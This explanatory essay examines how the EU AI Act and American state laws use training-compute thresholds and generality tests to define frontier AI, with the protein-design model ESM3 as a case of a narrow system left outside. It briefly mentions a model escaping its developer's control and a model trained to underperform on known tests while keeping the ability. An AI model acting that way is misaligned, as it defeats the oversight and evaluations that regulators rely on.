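# How legal definitions of frontier AI wrongly include or miss small and narrow systems

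## How laws decide which AI models to cover, and the two ways they err

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws against the most severe harms that artificial intelligence might cause. The American laws call the danger catastrophic risk, meaning roughly mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for a national version, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The EU's AI Act uses the term systemic risk for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers under these laws have to plan for such risks and report serious incidents, and some must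 also run safety evaluations or hire an auditor. These duties take money and staff time, and nobody proposes imposing them on a company that trains a spam filter, so each law has a scope rule that sets which models or companies it covers.

An ideal law would cover every dangerous model and no others, but legislators have not written one because nobody can measure danger directly. Danger depends on what a model can do, but also on things outside it, including who gets hold of it, what they want, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. Legislators therefore use a measurable substitute, usually the computing power spent on training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of that choice, Heim and Koessler (2024) reason that more computation in training tends to lower a model's error rate, which tends to bring more capabilities, which in turn tend to bring more risk.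 Each step holds only loosely, and they conclude that computing power is "a very crude proxy for risk".

### Counting the operations

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used when lawmakers first chose their thresholds, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

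For a large language model there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give in this form:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words it trains on). The 6 is approximately the number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works back from the error to correct the parameters.

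Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Three training-compute thresholds matter in current law. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission will usually treat a model that generates language as a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model with significant generality that can competently perform many distinct tasks. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The American states set their threshold at 10^26. The model in the example used 60 times the compute of the first threshold, 60% of the second and 6% of the third. Doubling both its size and its training text would raise its compute to 2.4 × 10^25, enough for the EU's systemic-risk class. Quadrupling both would raise it to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the American threshold.

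These figures are estimates. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30%, including multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved. Both the EU and the American states count later training, such as fine-tuning, along with the main run. But Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main run, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1%, and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

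Counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, show roughly how selective each compute threshold is. By mid-2025, the group had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*) and 33 at or above 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Only a handful had passed 10^26 (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). Epoch AI projects 239 models above 10^26 by 2030, so a threshold that covers only a few exceptional systems today may cover ordinary commercial products within a few years.

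### Four kinds of test

Compute is one of four things that legislators have tried to observe.

A compute threshold depends on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The developer can estimate this before training starts, and a regulator or cloud provider can check it afterwards against records of chip use. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, such as whether it gives real help with a cyberattack, which specialist testers can establish only once there is a model to test. A use-based category depends on what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants. This becomes clear when someone sells or deploys it for that purpose, and the seller or user normally has to classify it first, with a regulator checking later if at all. A test of developer size depends on the company's revenue or research spending, regardless of the model, and accountants can get these figures from the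 company's books in any year.

The tests differ most in how closely they relate to harm. Capability is much more closely tied to danger than compute is, so many people consider it a more natural basis for a law. But it is expensive to establish, and the result can depend on who does the testing. Evaluators have no standard method, small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and it is far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A developer with something to lose might also choose an easier test. Size is cheap to check and hard to dispute, but regulators can learn almost nothing about a particular model from it.

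### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Whichever test a legislature picks, its definition can err in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it covers a system that does not pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive if it leaves out a system that does.

| | Poses the risk | Does not pose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the law** | Correct | Over-inclusion |
| **Not covered** | Under-inclusion | Correct |

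The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes over-inclusion as "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Over-inclusion also makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted, because regulators have limited attention. Under-inclusion harms the public, and that harm is probably harder to notice. Companies will complain if a law covers them needlessly, but nobody has to report on a model the law doesn't cover, so an accident may be the first sign that the law missed it.

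It is also much harder to place a model in the right column of the table than in the right row. Anyone with the training records can tell whether a model is above 10^26 FLOP, but whether it poses a catastrophic risk is a judgement that people often dispute. Drafters avoided making that judgement by choosing a number. A claim that a law wrongly covers or misses a model is therefore only as strong as the evidence about how dangerous the model is.

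Moving a compute threshold mostly trades one error for the other, since a lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. For specialised systems, there may be no threshold that separates the two. If a harmless model of the oceans took 10^25 FLOP to train and a dangerous chemistry model took 10^22, any threshold low enough to cover the chemistry model would also cover the ocean model, along with hundreds of unremarkable language models in between. A legislature that wants to cover only the dangerous model has to consider something besides compute.

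### The definitions in late 2026

The American laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. New York first used a different test that included the cost of training, then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates. For Illinois, the threshold and revenue figure below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the later start for audits comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate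 Frontier AI* (2026). The EU dates come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the progress of the federal bill comes from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Law or bill | Training compute | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | Above 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text; must in fact be general | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
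| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumed) | Developer may contest; Commission may designate models below the line | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Foundation model; heavier duties if developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
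| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations | Foundation model; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending over three years | Introduced 23 July 2026 and referred to committee |

### Why legislators settled on compute

Every row of that table includes a compute figure, mostly for practical reasons. One is that compute gives earlier warning than a capability test can. A developer has to reserve chips and money months before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP.

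Outsiders can also check the compute figure. Cloud companies bill customers by hours of chip use, and they can work out the number of operations from those records without seeing the model's design or training data. To verify a claim about capabilities, an inspector needs access to the model and the expertise to test it. Compute is also awkward to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the underlying ability, but cutting compute without changing the methods will generally produce a weaker model.

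The last reason is cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, in 2024 prices. Those figures leave out staff and earlier experiments, so they surely understate the cost of developing such a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and it used only about a fifth of 10^26 operations. A threshold at this level therefore excludes university laboratories and most start-ups without a special exemption. This protection weakens with time. By the estimate that Heim and Koessler use, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies.

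Critics object that the thresholds are arbitrary. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for them, and points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. This objection seems right, but it only concerns where to set the threshold and how often to change it. Regulators can change a threshold if they have the power and the will. The European Commission has the power, but in April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and member governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

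Defenders of compute thresholds themselves raise a more basic difficulty. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with a great deal of compute may pose minimal concerns and that some trained with little could present significant risks, though they expect other laws to deal with some of the latter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concedes the same and gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A list of candidates is far from a weapon, but a small specialised tool had still produced something plainly hazardous. In some scientific fields, useful models need so little compute that a threshold would hardly restrict anyone.

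The awkward examples are specialised because the reasoning from compute to capability to risk is based on experience with general-purpose models. These models gain a wide range of abilities as they grow, including some that their developers did not plan. A narrow model, built for one task or field, mostly gets better at what it was built for, and whether this is dangerous depends far more on the task than on the number of operations. Legislators have partly allowed for this. Every definition in the table requires a model to be general as well as large, which excludes both harmless and dangerous narrow models, however much compute they use.

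## Speech, weather and chess models under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a model is general has to be settled before any question about its risks. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data, but the definition doesn't require this. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market, and it sets no numerical threshold.

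A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 51 defines a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whose developers must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

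The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out two ways a model can enter the smaller class. First, it may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Second, the Commission may designate a model because it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

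Both ways apply only to general-purpose models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities ...". A weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore carry no systemic risk in the legal sense, and neither would a small chemistry model that gave real help to someone making a poison. The Commission could not designate either model, because neither is general-purpose.

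### Rebuttal and designation

A developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption. It submits its arguments with the notification it must already send the Commission, and it has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected tool use. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

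The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notification, and it expects their level to rise. A developer whose model is just above 10^25 should therefore have a better case each year. Safeguards don't help the case, because the Commission will treat them as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

The developer must meet the extra duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

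Designation mainly guards against the Act missing models, because it can reach a general-purpose model below the 10^25 threshold. The list of criteria in *Annex XIII* of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. Like the threshold, parameters, data and compute measure size, so a small model would probably have to qualify through its users, autonomy or tools. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

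### The test of 10^23 FLOP and language

Article 3(63) contains no number, so a company reading it in 2024 could not easily tell whether its model was general-purpose. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability a general model should have, and it wanted a test small companies could apply cheaply. The indicative criterion in its guidelines therefore has only two parts, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language (as speech or text, including code), or images or video from text.

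The compute figure is a substitute for size. A recital in the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and 10^23 FLOP is roughly what training such a model takes. To justify the figure, the European Commission calculated the compute of eight widely used models with about a billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. The match is rough. One of the language models has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

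6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Only the smaller model is above the threshold, but if the Commission had used the recital's figure of one billion parameters instead, only the larger one would be.

The Commission first proposed a compute threshold of 10^22. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025), the draft also treated the compute figure and the ability to generate text or images as a presumption that a developer could rebut, while the final text treats them only as an indication. The Commission explains in a footnote that it chose the higher number because several of its original reference models were below 10^23, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those purely for research.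 It decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

That explanation concerns who was training models of this size, not what the models could do. A company that trained and sold one today would benefit from the higher threshold just as a university would. The law firm Freshfields points out that fewer models will be presumed to qualify under the change.

Language is the other half of the test because the Commission thinks models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output would. Models that generate images or video do fewer things, but the Commission included those that work from text prompts because people can ask them for almost any picture. This reasoning is sensible, since most models that can do many different tasks produce language. But plenty of language models do only one job,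 and the Commission had to deal with those separately.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose model if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks, while a model that fails the criterion is one if it exceptionally has significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines illustrate this with hypothetical models, nearly all trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

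| Hypothetical model | Training compute | Does it meet the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it can only do this |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it can only do this |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can only do this |
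| Filling in damaged parts of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can only do this |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it can only do this |
| Generating sound effects, with some poor speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it can only do this |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |
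| Language model without a wide range of abilities | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | No |

Chess and weather models produce moves and forecasts, so they fail the criterion however much compute their developers use, even before their narrowness is considered. A speech transcriber produces text, so compute and output alone don't distinguish it from a chatbot, and it is excluded only because of the exception for narrow models.

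The European Commission applies its own criterion a little loosely to the two image models. The criterion covers models that generate images from text, but a model that sharpens a photograph starts from the photograph. Under a literal reading, that model should fail the criterion, as the chess model does. The Commission counts it as meeting the criterion because it can generate images, and then excludes it as narrow. The model is excluded under either reading, but a developer of a less familiar image tool could reasonably wonder which one applies.

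A more serious weakness is that the examples give developers little help in deciding whether a model is narrow. In those that meet the criterion, the Commission concludes that the model is out of scope if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but only the sound-effects example helps a developer judge whether that condition holds. That model can produce speech, but the speech is of low quality and doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation. A developer can at least learn from this that a weak ability doesn't count as competence.

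The excluded models above the threshold are also all plainly narrow. The Commission gives no example of a large model that only translates, only writes code, or answers doctors' questions after training on medical text. Such models all produce language, and the work of each could be counted as one task or dozens, depending on how finely one divides it. A coding model writes websites, repairs databases and explains mathematics. It would be hard to persuade a regulator that such a model is narrow, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

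There is no example of the opposite exception, a general model below 10^23. The 3.8-billion-parameter model from the Commission's own calculations is a plausible candidate, since it is a widely used language model and its training compute is only a quarter below the threshold. The exception may matter more as developers build more capable models with less training. One way they do this is distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission doesn't require them to count the compute that trained the larger model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of capable models trained with comparatively little compute, is the best-known case for testing how much this matters.

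### Companies that modify someone else's model

Companies build many specialised systems by taking an existing general-purpose model and training it further, for example on legal documents or customer records. The Act doesn't specify when this makes the company responsible for a new model. Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

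The Commission made the limit relative because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the original compute covers a third as much training text. The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so another company would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to pass the limit. Training it on 50 billion tokens of medical text, a large collection, would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the original compute.

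If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For the model in the example, the limit would be 2 × 10^24 for a company that knew the original figure and about a sixtieth of that for a company that didn't. The medical modification would come close to the lower limit.

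A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one inherits that status, and the company takes on the full set of extra duties. This will be rare in the near future. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when the rule was still a draft, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, assumed that no existing modification in that class was large enough to count. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

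The rule protects thousands of small companies from duties that would make little sense for them. But a small modification can still change what a model is dangerous for. The Commission reasons that, above a third, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change, which implies that it should have foreseen the effects of smaller modifications. That works if the original model has systemic risk, because its developer already has to assess such risks. If it doesn't, a modest amount of training on hazardous material could produce a dangerous specialized model, and nobody would have a duty under these rules to assess the danger unless the Commission designated the model.

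### How much the exceptions repair

The guidelines handle the obvious cases of over-inclusion well. Without them, the developer of a large transcription model might have had to prepare documents meant for chatbot makers, or pay lawyers to explain why it need not. Companies with borderline models still have a problem. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post by lawyers on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, objects that "significant generality" remains undefined, so companies have to examine their models closely to know whether they are covered. It suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, to leave room for rapid technical change.

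A precise definition of generality might have been worse than the Commission's current criterion. If the Commission had required competence at 20 listed tasks, developers would have argued about the list, and it would have needed rewriting every year. The Commission has left itself the option of using benchmarks to judge generality later. For now, it promises to assess models case by case, and its FAQ calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The guidelines also aren't binding in court. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of Article 3(63), so a developer who follows the guidelines knows how the Commission intends to enforce the Act but can't be certain that judges will agree.

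In practice, developers classify their own models, and the Commission will hear about only some of their decisions. A company that accepts that its model is general-purpose, but denies that it has systemic risk, has to notify the Commission and argue the point. A company that decides its model is too narrow to be general-purpose does not have to notify the Commission, even if it used as much compute as the first company or more, because the duty applies only to general-purpose models. If it has misjudged its model, the Commission will have to find out from product descriptions, complaints or its own enquiries.

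The AI Office has limited capacity for such enquiries. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those prove insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With so few staff, the office could reasonably concentrate on the largest chatbots and leave borderline specialised models alone. That would spare some harmless companies, but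 it would also leave uncorrected the mistakes companies make when classifying their own models.

### Pressure to change the thresholds

The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines since July 2025, and there is no public sign that it has designated a model. Rebuttals are harder for outsiders to track because the Commission must protect the confidential business information developers send it.

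Most of the political argument has been about the higher threshold of 10^25. France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise it in order to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act. By February 2026 it had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

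A higher compute threshold would free the developers of ordinary chatbots that no longer stand out from systemic-risk duties. It would not affect developers of narrow models, who have no such duties at any level of compute. Other rules in the Act apply to some narrow systems because of how people use them, such as to sort job applicants, but those rules depend on a list of uses and not on scientific ability. A protein model such as ESM3 can therefore fall outside the EU's systemic-risk rules for the same reason as a chess program, although the possible consequences of misuse are very different.

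## ESM3, a protein model outside the EU definition

ESM3 is an AI model that designs proteins, the chain-like molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. The company EvolutionaryScale announced it in June 2024, and Biohub, a research organisation in California, now publishes it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein's sequence as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines the protein's function. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a model trained on sequence, structure and function together. Its developers turned all three into tokens, hid a random share of them, and trained the model to predict the missing ones. A user can give ESM3 part of a protein's description, such as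 a few amino acids that must sit close together, and have it fill in the rest.

The team's best-known result is a new green fluorescent protein, one of a family that makes some jellyfish glow and that biologists use to see inside cells. Its sequence is only 58% identical to the closest known fluorescent protein. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the researchers tested 96 designs in the laboratory and found one that glowed, though about 50 times less brightly than natural versions. They used it as the starting point for another 96, several of which were about as bright as natural ones. The protein is harmless, but the experiment showed that ESM3 can design working molecules that differ greatly from known ones.

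### Three sizes and a mistake about compute

EvolutionaryScale offered all three sizes of ESM3 through an online service, but released only a version of the smallest, ESM3-open, for anyone to download. The training figures in the supplement to the journal version of the paper, Hayes et al. (2025), agree closely with the 6 × P × D estimate.

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Reported FLOP | Access |
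|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | 1.4 billion | 300 to 320 billion | 2.5 to 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | Download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.47 × 10^22 | Online service |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Online service |

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed legal analysis of the model, wrongly gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, ESM3-open. That figure belongs to the largest version and is about 400 times too high for ESM3-open. Even the paper's other numbers for the small model, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, would produce only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The token count may come from Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which lists the data set of the whole family under the open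 version.

The mistake matters for the Commission's indicative test, which requires 10^23 FLOP of training compute and language output. The large version has ten times the compute threshold and fails only on language, while ESM3-open has less than 3% of the required compute and fails on both. Qureshi and colleagues chose the open version as their main example because a malicious user could most easily copy and run it, but it is also the version furthest from meeting the test.

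The medium version, which designed the fluorescent protein, is also below the threshold, at about a quarter of 10^23. A developer could therefore repeat the family's best-known result with a model that would not meet the Commission's test even if it could also write fluent English.

### ESM3 and the wording of the Act

The definition in Article 3(63), as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it doesn't matter whether users download ESM3 or access it online.

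The easiest condition in the EU definition for ESM3 to meet is that developers can build the model into many other products. Qureshi and colleagues point out that other software can use ESM3's output to rank or monitor proteins, and that laboratories can screen the candidates it generates.

Whether ESM3 performs many distinct tasks depends on how one counts them. The same paper lists five: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence that fits a given structure, labelling protein functions, and improving a design over several rounds. A biochemist would probably call these separate tasks, but a lawyer for the developer could call them all protein design, and nothing in the Act rules out that reading.

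The best argument that ESM3 is general comes from recital 98, the source of the billion-parameter figure. The recital also refers to training "using self-supervision at scale", in which the answers come from the training data itself, as with ESM3's hidden tokens. Every version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, so even the open one is arguably general under the recital, although it is far below the compute threshold. But recital 99's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video, which suggests that legislators were thinking of models with a much broader range. An older Q&A by the European Commission accepted that a model could be general within a single kind of data if that kind was flexible enough. It gave the same four examples and did not mention proteins.

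ESM3 falls outside the EU definition mainly because of the language requirement. Qureshi and colleagues take this to mean human language, partly because the Commission refers to speech. ESM3 does receive some human-language input, although they say it receives none at any stage. Hayes et al. built the function part of the model from written descriptions of proteins, using a vocabulary of 68,103 keywords, each a word or a two-word phrase. Users can include these keywords in a prompt, and ESM3 can predict them for a protein. This hardly makes it a language model in the Commission's sense, though, since it can't write sentences about the proteins it labels.

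The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", and Qureshi and colleagues think this description closely matches ESM3. The match seems weaker than they suggest. According to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, ESM3 doesn't explicitly model the physical constraints on proteins and relies on statistical patterns learned from evolution, but it does predict the positions of atoms in a physical object. The Commission used the example of physical systems to illustrate narrow models with the wrong kind of output, so it adds little to the questions of language and generality.

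The guidelines exclude a model that sings lyrics but does little else, and Qureshi and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that a model with no human language plainly can't qualify. The Commission excludes the singing model because it is narrow, and paragraph 20 of the guidelines contains the exception for general models that fail the indicative test. ESM3's status therefore depends on whether generality within biology is enough, and neither the Act nor the guidelines settle that. In practice, Qureshi and colleagues are probably right that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, because its developer has good grounds for deciding that the model isn't covered and nobody has overruled that reading.

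### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

The Act was clearly written with biological weapons in mind. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic ones and mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also includes these risks. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output for the Commission to consider.

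That example describes ESM3 almost perfectly. But the Commission can designate only a model that is already general-purpose, and the usual sign of generality in its guidelines is human language. Qureshi and colleagues see a contradiction, because a model that works with little except biological sequences may never count as general-purpose, in which case the annex would not apply to it.

The two texts can be reconciled. A chatbot also trained on protein or DNA data would be general-purpose, and the Commission could treat its skill with sequences as a reason to designate it as a model with systemic risk. Legislators may have had such a model in mind. The result would still be odd, because the same skill would have no legal significance in a separate protein or DNA model.

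### Whether protein sequences are a language

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, proposes two repairs that would not require changing the Act. Hopkins, a health-security policy adviser at Johns Hopkins University, wants the AI Office to publish general guidance on biological models, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would miss models that nobody brings to the office.

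One way to bring ESM3 under the definition is to count protein sequences as language. The guidelines refer to models that "generate language" without specifying human language, and the large version of ESM3 was trained with enough compute to qualify. Its developers, Hayes and colleagues, also compare proteins to language. They write of a "fundamental language of protein biology" and train ESM3 much as other researchers train text models.

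The comparison has some scientific basis. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* adapts a word game described by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which a player turns SHIP into BOAT one letter at a time, making an English word at every step. In the protein version, small changes turn one protein into another, and an earlier ESM model has to rate the sequence at every step as viable. In both cases, only a few of the possible strings of letters work. But a word has to mean something to a reader, whereas a protein has to fold and do a job in a cell.

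This difference matters because the Commission chose language on the grounds that it is used to communicate, store knowledge and reason. People can use English to discuss contracts, cooking or chemistry, but they can use protein sequences only to specify proteins. Hopkins's reply that ESM3 also does these things, in the language of proteins, therefore stretches the words too far. The more natural reading of "language" is human language, and a court would probably prefer it.

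A broader reading would also cover too much. If a set of symbols with rules for combining them is a language, then so is chess notation, and the Commission has said that chess models are outside the definition. The Commission could avoid this by adding only biological sequences, but then every protein or DNA model above 10^23 FLOP would meet the test, including one that only designs enzymes to break down plastic. Its developer would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. The change would cover the version of ESM3 offered through an online service with safety filters, but ESM3-open, which anybody can download, would still be below the compute threshold.

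Hopkins's other proposed fix is to recognise generality within biology, using the exception in paragraph 20. This fits the Act better because it depends on what a model can do. The exception also has no minimum compute, so it could cover ESM3-open as well. But it is hard to limit which models would count. Some weather models also forecast air quality, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones, which arguably makes them general within their own field. Hopkins would even count some narrow biological models, because one model's output can become another's input and the combination can do more than either. Much the same is true of weather models, whose forecasts other programs use to predict floods or harvests.

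The AI Office could apply the idea to biology alone, but its reason would be that biology is hazardous, and Article 3(63) is not about hazard.

Neither repair would by itself require anyone to test a model for biological risk, because the basic duties don't include such tests. The European Commission also notes that developers of open-source models may be exempt from some of those duties. The large version of ESM3 was trained with only about a tenth of the compute threshold for the systemic-risk class, so the Commission would also have to designate it as a systemic-risk model. Inclusion at the basic level would mean some extra paperwork for a harmless model that was wrongly included, and would achieve very little for a dangerous one.

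### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined. The quickest is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it. This would directly affect only one model, and the Commission would have to justify its decision, so the immediate risk of over-inclusion is small. But developers of other scientific models would reasonably wonder whether the same reading applied to them. The Commission would also have to show that ESM3's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and decide which models to compare it with, since ESM3 is excellent at protein design but can do almost nothing a chatbot does.

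Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines at the same time. The bluntest revision would remove the language requirement. Every model above 10^23 FLOP would then meet the indicative test, including the chess and weather models that the Commission deliberately left out, and their developers would have to show that the models were narrow. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest an explicit exemption from the language requirement, which would mostly clarify paragraph 20. Another of their suggestions, a test of generality within a specialised field, would have the same difficulty with weather models as Hopkins's version.

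A more thorough remedy is to amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. The Commission could then act on a dangerous protein model without classifying it as general-purpose, and leave chess programs alone. Of the four remedies, this best separates harmless models from dangerous ones, provided that the Commission relies on evidence of danger and not on the annex's criteria that measure size. Legislators would also have to change the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers only to general-purpose models, and both amendments would take a long time.

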